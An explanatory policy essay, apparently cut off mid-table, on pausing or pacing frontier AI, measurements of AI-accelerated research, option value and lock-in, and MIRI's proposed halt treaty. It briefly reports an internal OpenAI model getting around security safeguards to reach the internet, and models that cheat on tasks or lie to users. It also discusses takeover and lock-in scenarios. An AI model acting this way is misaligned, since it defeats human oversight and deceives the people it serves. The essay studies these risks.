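# Steering the path to artificial general intelligence: pauses, coordination and measures that keep options open

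## What is being steered, and who can steer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. The definition is loose, and some set the bar higher. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes AGI as a hypothetical level at which machines outperform people on most tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. The policy argument about their work starts from the claim that choices made in the next few years will shape how AGI arrives, and that some will rule out futures people may later want.

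Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, a step beyond AGI. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. These developers depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or chips.

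Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. It is "full" when no human takes part. The Indian Express uses the phrase only for the full version, while others use it for any loop in which AI speeds up development of the next AI. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether it has begun.

Proposals for slowing down also differ in how they would end. A pause stops specified AI work for a limited time or until a stated condition is met. OpenAI paused in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard reported that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models while it worked on safety and security. A halt has no set end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), through an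 international agreement to stop work toward superintelligence.

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Anthropic gave a small example on 30 November 2026, when it said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The term "pacing" is popular partly because it commits nobody to much. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing but does not yet ask for a slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term vague. Under IFP's own version, which would restrict only the riskiest automated research, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

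### Why people treat this as near-term

IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that they expect to fully automate their companies' AI research by 2028. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* why this is a concern. Each model would do more of the work on the next one, so the next one would arrive sooner and people would have less time to check it before it started helping to build its own successor.

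Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rulebook, includes a threshold for AI accelerating AI research. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 9 November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain. On 10 November the company disclosed, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. This determination rests on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic has seen from current models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2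 Astra, the first model it has offered to the public that reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own risk framework, according to the company's assessment, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than two decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100. In July, forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted October 2032 for a system that must, among other things, pass as human under expert questioning and get a robot to assemble a model car. Among the shorter forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that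 a system that fully automates AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under half. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a higher probability.

The short forecasts rely heavily on the November news, which came after the long forecasts were made. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle and that many of their premises are still hotly contested.

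### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic uses its own models to rate how large a part Claude, its AI model, plays in the company's research work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, at 26 percent for August, up from under 1 percent in February. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from this data. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A few months of self-graded data is weak support for that projection.

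OpenAI measures progress differently. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second OpenAI post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, gives a better idea of how reliable the intern is. Agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task on their own, now finish 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, so the intern fails most tasks of these lengths even though it can do some that would take days.

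The two success rates have still risen steeply. In March they were 23 and 13 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Results also vary by task. Agents complete 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that serve finished models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

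METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the figures on 20 November. According to press coverage relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

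Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

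The most important new evidence comes from METR researchers who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, saw internal benchmark scores and training data, and interviewed about fifteen staff. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

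Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked showing rivals how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

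The 26 percent, the research intern and the task success rates come from the companies themselves. METR produced the time horizons and the factor of two, but it calculated the factor of two from Anthropic's data and could publish only what Anthropic approved.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. On a graph of capability over time, a one-off speed-up makes a straight line steeper from that point on. In a self-sustaining loop, the line would keep curving upward, because each gain in capability would shorten the wait for the next by more than the growing difficulty of research lengthens it.

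Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name and had not seen the unredacted report, thinks the bend already implies a large rise in research labour. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more out of each chip. Growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so better methods must have. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, or three times as fast if compute and methods had contributed equally. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold rise in discovery takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that labour has risen about tenfold today. If that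 compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Her tenfold figure is close to Anthropic staff's own estimate. Users of the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

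There is also a fair amount of evidence that no such loop has started. People at Anthropic told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR suggests that the estimate may drop because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. According to the same article, the research group Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, which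 makes OpenAI's progress about a sixth faster, far short of double.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam supports this argument with evidence from real work. At an 80 percent success rate, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about sixteen inside OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times quicker, but a factor of three or four remains unexplained. Naam also points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training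 compute was not the cause. Both findings could be true if the money went into experiments and data, but the redactions make this hard for outsiders to check.

None of this rules out a loop that starts next year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it has little confidence in this view, which changed several times as it got more information.

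### Who holds a lever

No one actor controls the pace. The table lists the main ones, with what each can change.

| Who | Lever | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | When to train, what research a new model may do, what to release | The pace inside one company |
| Chip makers | Which customers get chips, and whether the hardware can help outsiders check its use | How much compute a developer or a country can gather |
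| US government | Federal law, export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, funding for its testing centre | The duties of US developers, and the size of the US lead |
| US states | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | What large developers must publish about safety, and which incidents they must report |
| China | Rules for its own developers, and the choice to join or refuse an agreement | Whether slowing down in the United States slows the world |
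| European Union | The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Testing bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Evaluations and what they publish from them | What lawmakers and the public know |

Developers can act fastest. Alongside its 14-day wait, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Only a government can impose that wait on a company that refuses, and so far the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejected Amodei's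 call for a slowdown. The state and European laws already in place govern testing and disclosure, and none limits how quickly developers can use models to improve their successors.

Federal power over AI is also spread across several agencies. Under IFP's plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security would tighten chip controls, the intelligence agencies would track foreign AI development, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. IFP would also use the existing US dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Outside testers have the least power. Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends on company policy, even for the six METR staff to whom Anthropic has promised "employee-like" access.

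Views on whether and how to use these levers fall into roughly five camps. The first wants an international halt. The second wants to slow frontier AI development without stopping it, and the third wants to build the ability to slow it and decide later whether to do so. The fourth wants the United States and its allies to reach AGI first, and the fifth opposes all new restrictions. The camps disagree on five questions: whether companies can hold back without a law, whether anyone can verify a slowdown, whether rival states would join one, how useful the extra time would be, and which steps people could later undo.

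## Why an early choice can decide which futures stay possible

The camps differ over policy, but much of their quarrel concerns a single argument about timing. Set out as numbered premises, it runs:

1. Several long-term outcomes are still possible, and what people do affects which one comes about.
2. Companies and governments could soon take some steps that nobody can undo.
3. People will know more about AI later than they do now.
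4. So a step that preserves choice has extra value, beyond its immediate costs and benefits.

There is also an unstated premise, that people will still be able to act on what they learn.

The leading developers accept that several outcomes are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. OpenAI writes that people must make "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", and that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Both companies have an interest in this view, since it makes careful AI companies part of the solution.

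Yudkowsky and Soares think people can choose whether to build superintelligence, but that if it is built with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, no matter who builds it or how carefully. Amodei, by contrast, considers stopping infeasible, so for him the main question is how to build it. Nearly everyone believes the future is open, but they disagree about which decision it depends on.

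### What it is worth to decide later

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open by studying land use. The early papers are *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and Claude Henry's work from the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later set out the simplest version of the model. In each of two periods, someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent. At first, nobody knows what each use will be worth in the second period, but they find out before the second decision.

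A planner who ignores the chance to learn works out the average benefit of each use and picks the higher. A planner who waits finds out the true benefits and then picks. The gain from waiting to choose is

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where "develop" and "preserve" stand for the second-period benefits of each use, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability. The first term is the average result of learning and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing first. The difference is never negative, because a planner who has learned something can always make the choice they would have made anyway. It is zero when no possible discovery would change the decision. The result also doesn't depend on fear of risk, since it holds for a planner who cares only about averages. Fisher remarks that ignoring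 future learning may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done it, himself included.

The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value*, named after environmental economists' term for the idea, gives a numerical example. Clearing a forest for farmland is worth 140. Preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting to find out has an expected value of 232, more than committing to either use now, but an analyst who compared only the two commitments would have cleared the forest.

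Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same point about business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a firm can build a factory now or wait, and it can't recover the money once it is spent. Next period the price of the product will go up or down and stay there. Even if the factory looks profitable on average, the firm may do better to wait, see the price, and build only if it has risen. The chance to build is like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, and building now uses up that right. Dixit and Pindyck therefore count the value of the lost option as part of the cost of investing. Fisher shows that their formula and the environmental one are equivalent.

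The theory doesn't imply that the extra value is large. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues estimated it for tropical forest in Costa Rica in 2002 and found that it justified some additional conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

The original proofs also cover simple cases, such as all-or-nothing choices, whereas slowing AI is a matter of degree. Later economists found that when choices are a matter of degree, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour the more flexible one. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. Under their definition of flexibility, restraint isn't always the more flexible choice. If today's investment sets a ceiling on what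 people can do tomorrow, investing more keeps more options open. Someone who wants faster AI development could therefore argue that early work on chips and models makes later choices possible.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on learning. Suppose that going ahead with a powerful AI system now has a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The average value of going ahead is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Never going ahead is worth 0, so if these were the only choices, giving up the system for good would be better.

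Developers could also wait a year, which lowers the payoff by 5, to test whether this system is one of the bad ones. If the tests catch every bad system, developers go ahead only with good ones, and waiting is worth 90 − 5 = 85. If the tests catch only a share d of the bad systems, developers go ahead with the rest, and waiting is worth 85 − 100(1 − d). This is better than stopping for good only if d exceeds 15 percent. If d is below 10 percent, even a clean test result is too weak to justify going ahead, so waiting loses 5 with no benefit.

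The 15 percent target is harder to reach than it sounds, because d counts only the bad cases that people both find and act on. Suppose the tests expose 60 percent of bad cases, but developers who fear their rivals hold back in only one in five of those. Then d is 12 percent, which is below the target, so waiting is worse than giving up the system. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, by 9 for every tenth of the good systems that testers wrongly condemn.

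People who are more optimistic about AI may still have reason to wait. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the chance of disaster changes.

| Chance of disaster | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting if tests expose every bad case | Share of bad cases that tests must expose for waiting to be the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | 85 | more than 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | more than 10% |
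| 1% | 89 | 94 | more than 50% |

If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, going ahead is worthwhile on average, but waiting a year is better if the tests are even slightly informative. At 1 percent, waiting is better only if the tests are good. Below 0.5 percent, even perfect tests wouldn't make up for the lost year. Two people can therefore accept the same theory and disagree about a pause, either because they estimate different chances of disaster or because they expect different results from the year's research. The value of a delay comes from what people can learn and act on, so a year in which nobody improves the tests has no benefit to offset the loss from waiting.

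### Why knowledge tends to arrive late

In the land model, people learn more as time passes, whether or not anyone builds. Technology often doesn't work like that. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when people understand it least. Early on, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Later, in Collingridge's words (quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

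Both halves of the dilemma count against the steering argument. If people learn about AI mainly by building and using it, a pause also stops some of that learning. But if they keep building in order to learn, businesses and armies come to rely on the systems, and by then the knowledge may be of little use.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience in managing environmental and safety risks, and finds that its extreme form is false. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and were still able to clean them up later, because even a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. The dangers of nuclear power and civil aviation were much harder to calculate, but engineers could build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

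The same article also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including newly identified causes of harm and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. AI seems to fit both descriptions, although frontier training is concentrated in a few companies, which is closer to the nuclear case. The article adds that catching up on pollution later works only if the damage can still be repaired and nature doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime. A policy of fixing AI's problems as they appear likewise works only if the early harm is repairable and no sudden collapse comes first.

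Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct. He recommended keeping several technical options available, so that nobody depends on just one, and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. A system of many small units is easier to change than one built around a few huge, specialised installations. By this standard, an economy that relies on two or three AI models from the same few data centres would be a poor choice even if all the models were safe.

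Another response is to prepare the means of control before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably start too late. They also warn that laws are hard to change once passed. Congress tried to anticipate home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost immediately. A badly designed AI law could close off options much as a hasty product release could.

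### How AI could make a choice permanent

The argument still depends on some steps being irreversible. Even for land, irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD notes that people may be able to recreate a forest that looks much like the lost one but has a different ecology. It isn't obvious why decisions about software, which engineers rewrite every day, should be harder to reverse than decisions about forests.

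The philosopher William MacAskill explains why an early choice can decide which futures stay possible in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can still change after that. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might change enormously over the following centuries, but the moment would still count as lock-in if it had ruled out many other futures. Lock-in in this sense is a strong form of path dependence, which means that earlier choices make some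 later choices easier and others difficult or impossible.

One way it could happen is that machines preserve somebody's values. Rulers have always died, and their successors have had ideas of their own. MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant power could get round this:

- It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution.
- It builds its police and military machines to obey that constitution, and to stop anyone from building machines that don't.
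- It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
- As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the original goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify the other's machines. The method might not need force, because future rulers may be able to choose the preferences of the minds they create and so design a population that supports the regime.

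This depends on being able to give an AGI a precise goal and confirm that the AGI has kept it. No developer can do this reliably today, and OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If developers never learn to do it, human rulers can't preserve their values this way, though machines might still preserve goals that nobody chose.

A decisive lead could also determine which futures stay possible. Forethought expects that if AI speeds up AI research enough, even a small lead could soon become an advantage that no rival can overcome. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that the leader might outgrow everyone else without having to fight, because whoever first collected the unclaimed resources of the solar system could gain perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the sun. MacAskill also thinks that star systems may be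 much easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of them could last indefinitely. These scenarios assume explosive growth. METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic is compatible with that assumption, but a doubling of speed is far from enough to establish it.

Humans could also lose influence gradually, without any ruler or race winner taking it from them. A company lets AI systems make a few decisions because they are quicker and cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. Governments do the same. Each step looks reversible, but after enough of them, officials may no longer understand the systems well enough to take the decisions back, and ordinary people may have lost the leverage that comes from being needed as workers and soldiers. How far this would go is uncertain, since organisations do abandon machines that fail them. Policy is difficult here because there may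 be no single step at which anyone would think to stop. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people partly addresses this worry, since OpenAI accepts that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

The decisive moment could come well before permanent control is technically possible. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks someone could already reach it.

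If permanent choices are coming, humanity could agree not to make them yet. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low and stable level. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. This purpose is much wider than that of a pause on AI, which gives researchers time to find out whether a system is safe.

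The proposal would require some body to prevent everyone else from acting early for a very long time, and a body with that much power could itself become locked in. A version of this problem arises in MacAskill's essay, where the world might commit to only a few minimal moral rules, which could then lead step by step to something much more rigid.

### Objections

Most empires and religions that expected to last forever didn't, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt lock-in. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette wheel spins unpredictably but comes to rest. Past arrangements broke down because leaders died, new inventions upset the balance of power and outsiders invaded. Advanced AI might weaken all of these causes. MacAskill also gives examples of losses that lasted. Pope Innocent III's crusade and its aftermath had wiped out Catharism,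 a Christian sect, by 1350, and it never recovered. Although few regimes have been permanent, much destruction has been, and that is enough to support the argument for steering.

Still, the reply shows only that the past may be a poor guide, not that lock-in is likely. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a judgment that nobody has the data to test. But the argument for caution could hold even if the figure were much lower, because it requires only a modest chance of a very large and permanent loss.

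The objection that waiting also closes off futures is harder to answer. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments that postpone action avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming, which may also be irreversible. With AI, Amodei fears that waiting would let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first, and Winter and Bullock suggest that powerful systems might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The usual reply is that these losses should be counted with the other drawbacks of waiting.

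Including rivals can change the answer. In the worked example with perfect tests, suppose there is some chance that a rival goes ahead during the year. If the rival would take the same gamble as the first developer, waiting still beats going ahead now unless that chance is above 95 percent. If the rival's system is certain to cause the disaster, waiting is better only while the chance is below about 9 percent. The argument against waiting, that someone else would build it, therefore depends on how likely that is and how much worse the other developer would be.

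The phrase "keep options open" doesn't specify whose options. In the economists' models, a single decision-maker makes both choices and counts all the benefits, but in practice a delay changes who gets to decide. MacAskill notes that a global dictator could leave every future open in principle, since he might later give up power or think carefully about his values. But everyone else would have lost their say, and a dictator who never has to hear an opposing view is less likely to reflect. A pause agreed by a few governments and companies is a far milder case, but it also lets them make the next decision. People who die during the pause from diseases that AI might have helped to cure lose their options altogether.

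Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted to shift influence over technology away from the interests that already dominate it and towards people who usually have no part in the decision. His admirers often leave this out. If that is the aim, a policy should be judged by how many people could later reverse it, and by what means. Emergency powers over AI that no court or election could end would fail that test, and so would a race that left one company in charge. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it proposes no procedure for making that decision.

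## The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt think building a superintelligence that nobody can control matters far more than any other irreversible step. No developer knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people give it. If the first one goes wrong, it could kill everyone or take power permanently, and people wouldn't get a second attempt. Governments can, however, lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

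The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked out this position in the most detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it, and Nate Soares is its president. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank whose president is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, wants a ban on superintelligence and on the most dangerous steps towards it. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, organises protests for a treaty to pause training of the most powerful general-purpose models.

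### Why one failure could be final

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the control problem to how developers build models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output is good enough, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers don't understand those numbers well enough to explain why a model made a particular choice, or to change them by hand to give it a particular goal. The resulting models are already unreliable. Users can talk models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users.

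Developers can tolerate failures like these because they can correct them afterwards. MIRI worries that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. If so, practice on weaker models may be poor preparation. This is the most contested part of the case. Today's misbehaviour is weak evidence about systems far more capable than any that exist, and Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend their view that developers will fail to solve the problem in time.

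They argue instead that governments should act even if the risk is much smaller than MIRI believes. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate a reactor's risks partly from how often its components fail, while the 10 percent is an opinion about something that has never happened.

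Advocates of a halt want it to last decades rather than a year. They argue that a short delay helps only if tests can expose the dangerous systems, and MIRI thinks nobody has such tests or is close to having them.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The demand used to be much smaller. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, no government imposed one, and that July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. He has since indicated that he did so because AI development would continue without him, and the letter failed for roughly the same reason.

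Later in 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a specific policy. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

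The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". The prohibition had no time limit, unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, which would have ended after six months regardless of what anyone had learned. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement.

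FLI has since asked for action that doesn't depend on a treaty. In *Statement*, published on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. He also wants governments to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

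US Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. This would limit the supply of compute rather than pause training itself, so a developer could still train a more capable model on the chips it already had.

### Why MIRI wants an off switch first

The case for a treaty rests on three claims: that the danger is real, that a treaty is the best remedy, and that states need one now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully for the last two claims than for the first. MIRI's policy work tries to fill this gap by comparing a halt with the alternatives.

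MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes four courses the world could take and assesses each for four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and lock-in of authoritarian rule or bad values.

- **Light-Touch** is closest to the present. Governments leave most decisions to the companies. MIRI expects companies to release very powerful models openly, which would help terrorists, and doubts that defences could keep up, because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.
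- **US National Project** means that the US government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Rivals might attack to prevent this. MIRI also thinks victory would be worthless, since the AI would end up with the power.
- **Threat of Sabotage** keeps AI weak by deterrence. Each country threatens to disrupt any rival project that goes too far, by cyberattack or by destroying data centres. It works only if countries can see each other's progress in time, and a mistake could start a war.
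- **Off Switch and Halt** has states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and then probably use them for a long moratorium.

MIRI puts the off switch first because states can agree on it without agreeing about the risk of extinction. A government that worries only about terrorism could still want the power to monitor frontier training and shut down a dangerous project. MIRI also expects building it to take years, which is a reason to start early. Once the switch exists, a disaster might lead to a short pause, giving states time to arrange a lasting one. MIRI would prefer that states act before a disaster, since humanity might not survive the first serious accident.

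Those who want to build the ability to slow AI and decide later whether to use it would agree with much of this. MIRI, however, already considers a halt the only sufficient response. It presents the off switch as the first step if a halt isn't yet politically possible.

MIRI's ranking depends heavily on its belief that superintelligence built soon would probably escape control. Someone who thought this unlikely would give more weight to war and misuse, and might rate the four courses much more similarly. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because MIRI says the halt would lower the risk of war if countries build the off switch together, but judges the other courses by what it expects rival countries to do.

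### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues' draft MIRI treaty has fifteen articles. The first bans developing or deploying superintelligence, which the second defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close existing methods are to producing such AI, states would also have to forbid work that materially advances towards it. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body under the council would handle daily operations.

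MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of operations used in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
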